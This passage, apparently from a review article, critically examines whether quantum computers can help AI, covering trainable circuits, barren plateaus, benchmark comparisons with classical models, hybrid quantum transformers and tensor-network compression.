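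That comparison does not establish an advantage over all classical methods. Huang and colleagues do not expect the 816-qubit model to be beyond classical simulation, so a classical program that knew the circuit's structure might do as well. They estimate that a model beyond classical simulation would use 34,304 shallow qubits, and they inferred its performance from an earlier experiment with 67 physical qubits. They calculate that about a million training samples would be enough, and that the quantum model would still outperform the Frontier supercomputer if Frontier ran for about 18,000 years. These estimates combine a proof, older data and a calculation, rather than a full training run at that size.

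The researchers generated the training data from a quantum model whose parameters they had chosen, rather than using language or images, and had a model of the same family recover those parameters. That match helped the quantum model but not the transformers. Huang and colleagues proved that a broader class of their models can represent any relationship between input and output strings, which in principle includes text, but the proof does not show that a model of text would be small or trainable. The quantum advantage also requires a distribution that classical computers cannot sample from, and ordinary language models already produce fluent text on classical chips. Huang and colleagues leave open which practical data would suit their models, and suggest adapting them to whole numbers and decimals as a next step.

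### Training an ordinary model on quantum data

A quantum computer could also help AI by producing training data, without running any part of the model. Suppose a quantum process turns a number x into ax + b, but calculating a and b from the laws of physics would take a classical computer far too long. If a quantum computer runs the process on two different values of x, a classical program can work out a and b from the results, then predict every other result without the quantum computer.

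*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) cites proofs that classical models with such data can be more powerful than any classical computation without it. One proven case uses classical shadows, the lists of random measurements described earlier. The 2021 preprint cites rigorous guarantees that a classical model trained on these measurements can predict properties of ground states, the lowest-energy states of physical systems, and recognize phases of quantum matter. The trained model can then run on ordinary chips.

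*Vast World of Quantum Advantage* notes that, even with data, classical models cannot learn to predict every quantum experiment unless classical computers are as powerful as quantum ones. The secret-pattern experiment also shows that measuring copies one at a time can produce data with almost no useful information. Data from quantum experiments are most naturally used in chemistry and materials science, where the questions are about quantum systems. A language model might learn something about molecules from such data, but training it would take no less computation.

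### Advantages that classical computers cannot predict

All these proofs cover cases that someone was able to analyse in advance. Huang, Choi and colleagues proved that analysing cases in advance must miss some quantum advantages. They considered the problem of deciding, for a given circuit, whether a quantum computer would have an advantage over a classical method called Pauli propagation. This method simulates a circuit by tracking how the quantity to be measured changes from gate to gate. It works well for most quantum circuits but fails for some.

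A quantum computer can efficiently decide whether Pauli propagation works for a given circuit by running the circuit on some randomly chosen cases and checking whether Pauli propagation gives the same results. No efficient classical algorithm can decide this correctly for every circuit, unless classical computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. The proof shows how to turn any such classical algorithm into one that efficiently solves all of those problems.

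The theorem compares quantum computers with only one classical method, but Huang, Choi and colleagues argue that predicting an advantage over all classical methods would be even harder. They also point out that large language models gained abilities that theory had not predicted, and they expect researchers to discover some uses of quantum computers only by trying them.

This is a good reason not to conclude from the lack of a proof that quantum computers will never help with language models. But the theorem covers circuits in general, and doesn't identify which of them have a hidden advantage or whether any of those would be useful for AI. Researchers can still analyse a particular proposal, as Tang did with recommendation systems. A claim that quantum computers will speed up a particular AI task still needs evidence about that task.

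## Experiments with trainable quantum circuits

Most of the theorems described so far concern algorithms that someone designed in full. With neural networks, engineers instead succeeded by building adjustable models, training them on data and keeping what worked, often before anyone could explain why. Researchers have tried the same approach with trainable quantum circuits, whose gates have parameters that a computer tunes like the weights of a neural network. Some of these circuits are short enough to run on today's error-prone quantum computers, and small ones can be simulated on a laptop.

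### How a trainable circuit learns

*When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) describes the usual training loop. One group of gates encodes the input, often by using each feature as the angle of a rotation. A second group, whose angles are the trainable parameters, transforms the resulting state. The quantum computer measures one or more qubits and repeats the run many times to estimate the average result. A classical computer then compares this average with the desired output and adjusts the parameters.

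The smallest example has one qubit, which starts in state 0. Rotating it by an angle a gives amplitudes cos(a/2) and sin(a/2) for states 0 and 1. If the input x sets one rotation and the parameter θ sets the next, the total angle is x + θ. If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average result is cos(x + θ). For x = 60° and θ = 0, the average is 0.5. If the correct output is 1, training should move θ to −60°.

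This output is a nonlinear function of x because x enters as an angle, even though every gate acts linearly on the amplitudes. Trainable circuits therefore avoid the difficulty of applying functions like ReLU to data stored as amplitudes, but each feature needs at least one rotation of its own. Larger circuits typically alternate layers of rotations with fixed gates that entangle neighbouring qubits.

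### Quantum kernels

A quantum kernel uses a quantum circuit only to measure how similar two data items are, and the circuit has no trainable parameters. The circuit encodes each item as a quantum state, and the kernel is the squared overlap of the two states. To estimate it, the computer repeatedly encodes one item, runs the other item's encoding backwards and counts how often every qubit returns 0, which happens every time if the items are identical. A support vector machine, a standard classical method, then labels new items by their similarity to the training items. A training set of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, which takes about 510 million runs on the quantum computer at 1,024 runs per pair.

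Quantum kernel classifiers have a proven advantage on one constructed problem. According to Hur, the problem's labels depend on the discrete logarithm, which Shor's algorithm can compute efficiently. If classical computers cannot do so, no efficient classical learner does significantly better than guessing, while a quantum kernel classifier is highly accurate. Whether any natural dataset behaves like this is an open question.

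On ordinary data, the overlaps tend to shrink exponentially as qubits are added. Suppose each feature rotates its own qubit, and two items differ by 90° in every feature. Each qubit contributes a factor of cos²(45°) = ½, so with 50 features the kernel is about 10^−15, and no practical number of runs could distinguish it from zero. Scaling all the angles down to a tenth raises the kernel to 0.73. But for small angles, the product of these factors is almost exactly e^(−D/4), where D is the sum of the squared differences between the features. That is the Gaussian kernel, which classical support vector machines have used for decades. *Matched but Not Better* (Siraj, Habib and Ruban, 2026) cites results showing that entangled quantum kernels also come close to Gaussian or simple polynomial kernels once researchers tune the scale.

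### The cost of a gradient

Training a circuit requires the derivative of its output with respect to each parameter. For common rotation gates, the parameter-shift rule gives this derivative exactly as ½[f(θ + 90°) − f(θ − 90°)], where f is the average result. In the one-qubit example, f is −0.87 at θ + 90° and 0.87 at θ − 90°, so the derivative is −0.87 and θ should decrease. Each run returns only +1 or −1, so estimating f to within about 0.01 takes 10,000 runs.

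The rule requires running the circuit at two settings of every parameter. Classical neural networks avoid this with backpropagation, which saves each layer's output during the forward pass. It then works backwards from the error, reusing those outputs to find all the derivatives in one pass. For a language model, this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, however many parameters the model has.

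Suppose a quantum model had 10^12 parameters, like a very large language model, and the computer could do a million runs per second. With one run at each of two settings per parameter, one gradient step would take 2 × 10^12 runs, or about 23 days. Wakeham estimates that GPT-4's training took about three months, which is enough time for about four such steps. With 10,000 runs per setting, one step would take over 600 years.

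A million runs per second is far too optimistic, because a circuit with a separate gate for each parameter would have to execute a trillion gates in each run. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (Abbas, King and colleagues, 2023) includes the length of the circuit in its estimate, so the time needed for one gradient grows as the square of the number of parameters. It assumes a machine with 100 qubits and about a millisecond per parameterized operation, which gives about a day per gradient for a model with some 9,300 parameters. For 10^12 parameters, the same formula gives about 32 trillion years.

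Changing all the parameters at once in random directions requires only two settings per step. But Abbas and colleagues show that the estimate becomes noisier as parameters are added, so the number of runs still has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) examines the computation needed to find a related gradient, which describes how the output depends on each input feature. In the quantum classifiers tested there, the ratio of this computation to that needed for a prediction grew as the cube of the number of features, whereas it stays constant in a classical network.

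### Quantum forms of backpropagation

A quantum computer cannot save its intermediate states for reuse. Abbas and colleagues therefore asked whether some other method could find the whole gradient with about as much computation as running the circuit, multiplied by at most the logarithm of the number of parameters. They proved that this is impossible in general when the input is an unknown quantum state and the computer measures one copy at a time. There is no such proof for ordinary data, but none of the methods they reviewed is that efficient in general. Randomness alone does not prevent efficient backpropagation, because they also showed that it is possible in a comparable classical model, a chain of random steps on ordinary bits.

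They then designed an algorithm that measures many copies of the quantum state together and disturbs them so little that it can reuse them. The number of quantum operations grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, as in classical backpropagation. However, a classical computer has to maintain its own description of the state, and the size of that description generally grows exponentially with the number of qubits. This is feasible for 20 to 40 qubits. Avoiding the exponential growth in general would also solve a hard open problem, how to efficiently predict many properties of an unknown state from a few copies.

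Some restricted circuits can be trained more efficiently. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) describes circuits whose adjustable gates commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. The computer can then estimate the derivatives in parallel, and some of these circuits match the efficiency of backpropagation. However, requiring the gates to commute narrows the choice of circuits.

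In October 2026, *Compass in the Mirror* (Lin and Chen) presented a way to obtain the whole gradient for another special design, the Hopf ansatz, which arranges rotations in a binary tree that can produce any quantum state. If the state's amplitudes are real numbers, each measurement contributes to every derivative. If they are complex, about half of the derivatives come from a separate set of measurements. In both cases, the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy grows only as log log M, where M is the number of parameters. The method needs at most a logarithmic factor more gates and memory than evaluating the circuit once. But the tree has about as many parameters as the state has amplitudes, so a trillion parameters would control only 40 qubits, and a classical computer could calculate all the amplitudes in about a trillion steps. The method also requires a special controlled version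 of the quantity being measured.

*Quantum neural network equipped with backpropagation on a qudit processor* (September 2026) reports an experiment that trained a network on hardware whose basic units have more than two levels. A classical device calculated the gradients from vectors recorded for each layer, but a fully quantum version remains a proposal.

None of these results gives a general method for large circuits. Even a method that matched backpropagation would not make a quantum model as fast to train as a classical one, because at a millisecond per operation, computing one gradient for a trillion parameters would still take about 32 years.

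### Barren plateaus

The gradient may also be too small to measure. In a barren plateau, the output is almost the same for nearly all parameter settings, and the variance of the gradient shrinks roughly as 2^−n for n qubits. With 20 qubits, a typical derivative is about 0.001. The random error of an average over S runs is about 1/√S, so detecting that derivative takes about a million runs, or one second at a million runs per second. With 50 qubits, a typical derivative is about 3 × 10^−8, and detecting it takes about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at the same rate. Every ten more qubits multiply the time by about a thousand.

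A simple case shows where the flatness comes from. Suppose training tries to maximize the probability that all n qubits return 0, and each qubit starts at a random angle. Each qubit returns 0 half the time on average, so the average probability that they all do is 1/2^n. Turning one qubit the right way raises this probability, but it stays almost zero because the other qubits are still at random angles. Deep circuits, hardware noise and high entanglement can also cause barren plateaus.

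*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) gives a general geometric explanation. A circuit's output can be written as the inner product of two vectors, one for the input state and one for the measurement as transformed by the circuit. Both vectors have exponentially many entries, and two unrelated vectors of that length are almost always nearly perpendicular. Designers therefore avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit so that the inner product is taken in a much smaller space.

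### Trainable but easy to simulate

That restriction often lets a classical computer do the same work. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 qubits and five layers of gates between neighbours, and its output depends on a single measured qubit. At most ten qubits can influence that measurement. If the input state is simple, a classical computer can leave out the other 990 and calculate the output from 2^10 = 1,024 amplitudes.

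Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven widely used approaches proven to avoid barren plateaus, including quantum convolutional networks, circuits with built-in symmetries and circuits that start with small angles. In every case they found a small space that a classical computer could identify and use to simulate the training. They could usually locate that space from the proof that the gradients were large. For some inputs, a quantum computer must first measure the initial state, but the classical computer can then train the model alone.

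The argument covers the common models one by one and does not prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate. Cerezo and colleagues point out that a simulation that is efficient in theory may still be impractical. If the number of steps grew as n^10 for n qubits, simulating 100 qubits would take 10^20 steps. They also note that the proofs concern typical random settings, so a circuit might still train well from a carefully chosen starting point in an otherwise flat landscape. They constructed a trainable circuit that falls outside their argument, though they call it highly contrived.

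A reply from 2024, *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, proved that some trainable models, built around functions that are hard for classical computers to evaluate, cannot be replaced by efficient classical ones. Tomašev and colleagues note another exception, the generative models of Huang and colleagues. These results refute the claim that trainable circuits are always easy to simulate, but none provides a circuit useful for text or images. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes the exceptions built to imitate Shor's algorithm as artificial and of little practical use for machine learning.

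Two papers from November 2026 do little to change the situation. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) agrees that avoiding a barren plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. But classical computers can simulate all of its plateau-free examples, and it claims no quantum advantage. Röseler, Willsch and Michielsen (2026), in *How to find expressible and trainable parameterized quantum circuits?*, proved that no procedure can decide for every family of circuits whether it has a barren plateau. They propose searching for good circuits instead, and their search found some that can represent a wider range of functions with less than a sixth of the parameters. A wider range does not guarantee better predictions, so these circuits still need to be tested on data.

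### Benchmarks against classical models

In the most influential test, *Better than classical?* (2024), Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld compared 12 popular quantum models with ordinary support vector machines and small neural networks, which were not the best classical models available. They used 160 small datasets, which they generated from six types of yes-or-no classification task. They ran all the quantum models in simulation, with at most 18 qubits.

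Bowles and colleagues divided the models into quantum neural networks, kernel methods and convolutional networks, and a classical model had the best overall ranking in each group. Among the neural networks, the classical model came first in four of seven benchmarks, and a hybrid that replaces one layer of a classical network with a quantum circuit came first in the other three. Nearly all the quantum models did badly on what should have been the easiest task, separating two classes with a flat boundary.

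Bowles and colleagues also removed the entangling gates, which turns a circuit into separate single qubits that any laptop can simulate. Many models did as well or better without them. The leading hybrid lost no accuracy, which suggests that its accuracy came mostly from its classical layers. Two other models got worse, but the researchers could not tell whether the loss of entanglement was the reason or whether a better design without it would have done as well.

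These results contradicted much of the published literature. Of 55 earlier papers that Bowles and colleagues reviewed, about 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported that it had not. They used a simulation to show how selective publication alone could produce such a record. Quantum models scored 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65, but each of 100 researchers tried 20 quantum models and published only the best, which raised the average published quantum score to 0.74.

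Later benchmarks mostly agree with theirs. Siraj and colleagues compared two quantum models with five tuned classical ones on six medical datasets, giving every model the same four inputs. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Neither quantum model significantly beat any classical one. The quantum kernel's average score was 0.006 below that of the classical Gaussian kernel, close enough to count as equivalent by their criterion. A version without entanglement did equally well. They also cite a comparison on nine other datasets, partly run on IBM hardware, that found no significant quantum advantage in any of 29 tests.

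The results were also sensitive to the set-up. When the scale of the angles was not tuned, the quantum kernel scored between 0.48 and 0.59, little better than guessing. The main simulations used exact kernel values. When Siraj and colleagues added gate noise and estimated each value from 1,024 runs, the average score fell by 0.054, mostly because of the limited number of runs.

*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of quantum and classical models, including some that learn by trial and error. The quantum models did not outperform the classical ones in overall accuracy, stability or training time, although they showed some promise in limiting false positives.

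Some results favour quantum models. *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026) compared quantum and classical models at detecting network intrusions on four datasets. Tuned classical models matched or beat the quantum ones overall, with two narrow exceptions. A quantum kernel ranked attacks better than its closest classical counterpart, and on one dataset a hybrid model with four qubits caught more attacks than the best classical model when both were limited to 1% false alarms. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

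*Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports a much broader lead. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its quantum models beat a classical support vector machine and a classical convolutional network by margins that grew with the amount of data or the number of features. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because well-designed classical networks have long reached about 99.4% accuracy on the full MNIST images. Bowles and colleagues also found that quantum studies often shrink the images or use only two of the ten digits, which changes the difficulty of the task. A simple linear classifier can tell 0 from 1, for example. According to *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026), the field still has no standard benchmark that would settle such disagreements.

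### What small simulations cannot show

A simulator that stores every amplitude at 16 bytes needs about 4 megabytes of memory for 18 qubits and 18 petabytes for 50. Simulated benchmarks therefore stay small, and classical computers can already run the models in them at the sizes tested. These benchmarks can show whether a quantum model's predictions suit a dataset, but not what a circuit too large to simulate would learn. Bowles and colleagues add that results on small datasets do not carry over to large ones, since deep learning behaves very differently with a lot of data.

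Gundlach and colleagues think quantum neural networks are at a disadvantage, because much of machine learning advances by experiment and researchers cannot yet run the relevant experiments at scale.

But simulations also avoid work that a real quantum computer would have to do. A simulator can read probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from repeated runs. It can also use ordinary backpropagation by storing the state after every gate, which, according to *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026), takes memory proportional to the number of gates times 2^n for n qubits. A quantum computer can't do either. Error correction would remove gate errors and the barren plateaus they cause, but each run would still return only a few bits, and the parameter-shift rule would still require running the circuit at two settings of every parameter.

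## Experiments that put quantum components inside transformers

Researchers have also built hybrid transformers, which contain small trainable quantum circuits but run the rest of the model on ordinary chips. The classical part can still store, copy and reuse numbers, which avoids most of the obstacles to a fully quantum transformer. But many hybrids, like the early design QSANN, leave the most computationally demanding step of attention to the classical computer. *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that ran a model similar to QSANN on 28 qubits of Wukong, a 72-qubit Chinese processor.

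Most of these experiments measure perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

### Quixer, a language model with six qubits

*Quixer* (Khatri, Matos and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results for a quantum transformer on a practical language task. The model turns each of the last 32 words into a small circuit. A classical matrix converts each word's vector of 512 numbers into 96 gate angles for six qubits. The model then forms a weighted sum of the 32 circuits and applies a cubic polynomial to it. The result contains products of up to three words' circuits, and these products replace attention. Measurements of the six qubits give 18 numbers, which a classical network turns into probabilities for the next word.

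On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, Quixer reached a perplexity of 122.0. With vectors of 96 and 128 entries, ordinary transformers reached 100.1 and 97.0, and FNet, which replaces attention with a fixed formula that has no trainable parameters, reached 120.5 and 117.7. So the quantum mixing of words worked about as well as a fixed classical formula and clearly worse than attention. Khatri and colleagues matched the models by vector length, not by total number of parameters.

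All the tests ran on a simulator, which could add up the circuits directly. A quantum computer would succeed at this only 7.6% of the time, on average across the tests, so it would have to discard about 12 of every 13 runs.

*Variational Quantum Transformer Architecture for Synthetic Language Generation* (Hager, Kölle and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design, tested on text far simpler than ordinary language. It used six simulated qubits and a vocabulary of four tokens. One task was to continue the repeating text "AAA BBB CCC". A classical transformer with 700 parameters did this perfectly in all three training runs. The most accurate quantum version, with 244 parameters, averaged 57% and succeeded fully in only one run. The classical model trained for 800 passes through the data and the quantum ones for 20, so the comparison does not show how well the quantum models would do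 with equal training.

### A hybrid that writes Chinese text

Kong, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation*, trained two larger hybrids on 1.6 gigabytes of Chinese text, again in simulation. One uses ten-qubit circuits in place of the query matrices, which reduces the model from 149 million parameters to 133 million. The other uses them in place of one matrix in each feed-forward layer, which reduces it from 7.75 million to 6.72 million. Both hybrids trained stably, but training failed when the circuits replaced all four attention matrices, or all three feed-forward matrices, in the smaller model. Kong and colleagues judged the quality of the text from sample answers.

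According to their parameter list, each replaced matrix in the smaller model had 524,288 weights. Its replacement has a classical layer that compresses 512 numbers to 20, a circuit with 40 trainable angles, and a classical layer that expands the circuit's output to 1,024 numbers. Together these have 12,348 parameters, and all but the 40 angles are classical. The saving comes almost entirely from compressing the data, which a purely classical module could do just as well. Kong and colleagues did not train such a module for comparison.

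They also report that this model needs about 13% less classical computation. But they estimated this figure by treating the circuit as a classical layer with the same number of inputs and outputs, so using that classical layer instead would give the same saving.

### Two-qubit adapters in Llama

In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added a quantum component to Meta's existing Llama 3.1 8B model instead of training a hybrid from scratch. They kept the model's eight billion weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small module inserted into one attention layer.

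The adapter divides a token's vector of 4,096 numbers into 1,024 groups of four, loads each group into the amplitudes of two qubits and rotates it with a gate. The rotation matrix is Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and K is a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. This formula, the Cayley transform, gives a rotation for any such K. Each group has its own K with six free numbers, so the adapter has 6,144 parameters. Measurement loses the signs of the rotated numbers, so the program gives each output the sign of the corresponding input.

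The adapter lowered Llama's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.877 to 8.752, or 1.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 69.3% to 69.5%. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter and measured these gains on classical computers. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered perplexity further, to 8.585, but had about 2,700 times as many parameters.

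They then ran the adapter for short answers on a 156-qubit IBM processor. One token took about three minutes, and a run of 1,328 circuits, enough for 83 tokens, took 4 hours and 24 minutes. A classical chip can do the adapter's work for one token with about 16,000 multiplications, or 0.0002% of the roughly eight billion the model needs. With the adapter on the processor, the model correctly answered two MMLU questions that the original got wrong. These were selected examples, so the overall scores are better evidence.

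Larger rotations might help more, but current hardware is too noisy for them. In simulations that applied IBM's error rates to a smaller model, SmolLM2, three-qubit rotations increased perplexity 35-fold. For two-qubit rotations with noise, the paper gives conflicting perplexities of 34.92 in the text and 45.50 in a table. The model scored 35.31 without adapters, so if the table is correct, noise more than cancels the gain.

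### Replacing blocks of a 30-billion-parameter model

In November 2026, a group that included some of the same researchers went further and removed parts of a large model (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*). The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The group replaced eight consecutive blocks, which held about five billion parameters, with one module of 145,281 parameters.

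The module mixes the 2,048 numbers in a token's vector by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern with trainable scales. It then divides the results among 32 eight-qubit circuits. Each circuit encodes 64 numbers as angles and returns 64 measured averages. A classical readout layer converts these averages into outputs, and a second mixing step combines them. The readout layer has 90% of the module's parameters, and the trainable gate angles make up 1.3%.

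Replacing transformer blocks with the quantum module removed 16% of the model's parameters and raised perplexity on WikiText only from 8.67 to 8.75. The replaced blocks came from the middle of the network, where they matter least. Deleting them without a replacement gave a perplexity only about 8% higher than using the module, by a slightly different measure. The module's mixing steps alone, without circuits or readout, came within 1% to 3% of the full module. The module also received extra training on text, while the original model did not.

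Amoussou and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on a single block near the start of the network, where deletion does much more damage.

| What takes the block's place | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|
| Original block | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| Mixing steps only | 12.05 |
| Full module with trained circuits | 9.23 |
| Full module without entanglement | 8.99 |
| Full module with circuits fixed at random angles | 9.08 |
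| Classical network of about the same size | 9.01 |

The figure for the classical network is the average of three training runs, while the figures for the other trained replacements come from one run each. The circuits and readout together clearly help, because the mixing steps alone are no better than deleting the block. But the circuits don't need training or entanglement to help. Circuits with random angles and a trained readout worked at least as well, and so did the classical network. Amoussou and colleagues repeated the test without entanglement once and got nearly the same result, but they consider the evidence too limited to rank these versions.

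The module also processes each token separately, so it cannot replace the attention that the deleted blocks performed. This may partly explain why replacing 16 scattered blocks with 16 modules raised the perplexity to 149.

On the same IBM processor, the module for the eight blocks needed three jobs per token, each taking about 1.5 minutes. In two 15-token answers, the hybrid's top choice for the next token matched the original model's 15 times in one and 13 in the other, as it did in a noiseless simulation. So the circuits worked on real hardware, but evaluating the WikiText test set this way would take about a million jobs, or nearly three years. The perplexities in the table all come from simulation.

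### What more qubits bought in vision transformers

If larger circuits made transformers steadily better, small experiments would be more promising than their results suggest. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Scaling Laws of Quantum Vision Transformers*, looked for such a trend in models that divide an image into patches and process them like tokens. Quantum circuits produced the queries and keys. They simulated models with 5 to 25 qubits and 3 to 12 layers, trained on 5,000 to 30,000 images, and fitted this formula to the error on new images:

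L = L∞ + A_q q^−0.496 + A_ℓ ℓ^−0.457 + A_D D^−0.452

Here q is the number of qubits, ℓ the number of layers and D the number of training images. L∞ is the error that would remain however large all three became, and the A's are fitted constants. Because the exponent for qubits is close to one half, halving the qubit term takes about four times as many qubits. Going from five to ten qubits consistently and substantially lowered the error, but the gains from adding more were smaller and less reliable.

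These gains could come from the models' larger size rather than from quantum effects. The models use one qubit for each entry of a patch's vector, so adding qubits makes the vectors longer and the classical layers larger. Going from 5 to 25 qubits increases the classical parameters in each layer from 245 to 5,225. Li, Gao and colleagues did not compare their models with ordinary transformers of the same width.

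They suggest that extra qubits can replace classical parameters. For instance, their formula predicts a lower error for a network with ten qubits and 2,670 classical parameters across three layers than for one with five qubits and 2,940 across twelve layers. But the first network is simply wider and shallower, and a designer could make the same change in a classical transformer.

### Size, speed and energy

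A laptop could simulate any single circuit from these five experiments.

| Experiment | Qubits per circuit | Amplitudes to track | Where the circuits ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 6 | 64 | Simulator |
| Kong and colleagues | 10 | 1,024 | Simulator |
| Aizpurua and colleagues | 2 | 4 | Simulator and IBM processor |
| Amoussou and colleagues | 8 | 256 | Simulator and IBM processor |
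| Li, Gao and colleagues | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 | Simulator |

The first row includes only the six qubits that hold Quixer's data, and a real device would need about 14 in total. The last row is so small because the circuit uses only basis states in which exactly one qubit is in state 1. Its 25 qubits therefore have only 25 nonzero amplitudes instead of 33 million, and a 25 × 25 matrix describes the whole circuit.

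The improvements reported from the five experiments are in perplexity, image-classification error or the number of parameters. None of the experiments measured a gain in speed or energy efficiency from using a quantum computer.

### Quantum-inspired compression

Multiverse Computing, the company behind the Llama and Qwen experiments, also developed a compression method that does save energy but uses no qubits. *CompactifAI* (2024) describes the method as "quantum-inspired" because it uses tensor networks, which physicists developed to describe quantum systems of many particles. A tensor network replaces one large table of numbers with several smaller, connected ones.

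For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A simple tensor network approximates it as a sum of terms, each built from two 64 × 64 matrices by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Each term takes 8,192 numbers to store, so 1,000 terms need 8.2 million, about half the original. The number of terms, called the bond dimension, determines how closely the sum can match the original matrix. Engineers then retrain the compressed model briefly to recover some of the lost accuracy.

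*Multiverse Computing CompactifAI* (Fovet, Chamoli and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary Nvidia GPU. On 104 questions, the compressed model used 30% less energy than the original when answers were limited to 200 tokens, and 39% less when the limit was 1,000. Part of the 39% saving came from shorter answers, since energy per token fell by about 26%. Most quality scores changed little, although factual correctness fell from 0.607 to 0.573 with the 200-token limit. The test did not count the energy needed to compress the model, or directly compare the model with one compressed by quantization, the common method of storing weights with fewer bits.

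*A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) later combined tensor networks with two other GPU speedups, faster low-level code and speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a process that needs less compute drafts several tokens for the main model to check.

"Quantum-inspired" can also describe classical attention modelled on quantum circuits. *Quantum-Inspired Self-Attention in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested such a design in a small version of GPT-1 that read only 16 tokens at a time. The design made fewer word errors than standard attention with the same number of parameters. The simulated quantum versions took orders of magnitude longer to train than the classical models. Any benefit from these classical methods is available now and is not evidence that quantum hardware would add more.

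### What a convincing test would look like

A convincing test has to separate the circuit's effect from that of the classical layers around it. A study by Chen and others reported a gain of about three points from adding a one-qubit circuit but did not isolate the circuit's effect. Chen (2026) later did so, in *Investigating Quantum-Embedded Transformers on Classical Datasets for Cross-Modality Classification*, by replacing only the circuit with a simple classical function that had the same number of inputs and outputs. On breast cancer data, three of four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the four-qubit circuit scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the classical version, but with eight qubits the classical version scored higher.

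The classical replacement should also be strong. In *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026), classical layers built from the kind of rotation that acts on a single qubit beat shallow entangled circuits on all the image benchmarks, with less computation.

Matching the total number of parameters does not ensure a fair comparison between quantum and classical models. *QTrans* (2026) compares a quantum sentiment classifier with classical models whose totals are within 1% of its own. But 24,008 of the quantum model's 24,382 parameters are word vectors, and only 64 are in quantum circuits. A 1% difference is about 240 parameters, which is large compared with the 374 that are not word vectors.

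The best result for quantum models with so few parameters comes from *Parameter-Efficient Quantum NLP for Paraphrase Detection* (2026). The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Over ten training runs, a quantum model averaged 75.5% accuracy and beat six classical models of similar size, all with fewer than 3,000 parameters. It led the strongest of them by three points on F1, a score that combines missed paraphrases and false alarms. The parameter counts were not exactly equal, and the researchers expect that matching them exactly would probably reduce the lead. This is some evidence that quantum circuits can use a few thousand parameters well, but models on ordinary computers don't need to be this small.

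The test should also use a realistic number of measurements, because the quantum kernel that Siraj and colleagues tested scored lower when they limited that number.

To support a claim about speed or energy, researchers would have to measure the whole hybrid, including data loading, repeated runs and error correction, and compare it with a GPU running a well-compressed classical model of the same quality. Amoussou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their module with established compression methods or with a shortened, retrained model.

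The circuit would also have to be too large to simulate, because otherwise a GPU could do the same work. That would make training much harder, since all five experiments trained their circuits in simulation and this would no longer be possible. Each of the 32 circuits in the Qwen module has 60 trainable gate angles. With two settings per angle and 8,192 runs per setting, the parameter-shift rule would need about a million runs of each circuit to get the gradient for one token. At the speed of the IBM runs, that would take about nine hours per token, even though these circuits are small enough to simulate on a laptop.

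## What quantum hardware has shown by the end of 2026

The hybrid language models that ran on IBM's 156-qubit processor used circuits of only two or eight qubits, partly because larger circuits would have been too noisy.

The number of logical qubits limits the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues' film-review classifier, for example, would need almost 60.

The error rate per logical operation limits how long a calculation can be. If each operation fails with probability p, a program of G operations has a probability of about e^(−pG) of finishing without a failure. With p = 0.001, a program of 1,000 operations succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 almost never does.

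The number of operations per second determines how long the user waits. The fourth quantity is how fast the machine can load classical data, such as text or trained weights. Loading a number usually takes at least one gate, so a machine with slow gates also loads data slowly.

### How error correction works and what it costs

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one bit flips, the computer can correct it by majority vote. A quantum computer can't read its qubits to take such a vote, because measuring them would destroy their amplitudes.

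The computer can instead spread one qubit's amplitudes over three entangled qubits, as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. One extra qubit then checks whether the first two qubits agree, and another checks whether the last two agree. If the middle qubit flips, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩. The middle qubit differs from its neighbors in both |010⟩ and |101⟩, so both checks report a disagreement. The computer learns which qubit to flip back but nothing about α or β.

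Practical codes must also repair errors that change the sign of an amplitude, which takes more qubits. The Steane code uses seven qubits, plus extra qubits for the checks, to repair any single error. A classical program called a decoder uses the check results to work out which errors probably occurred.

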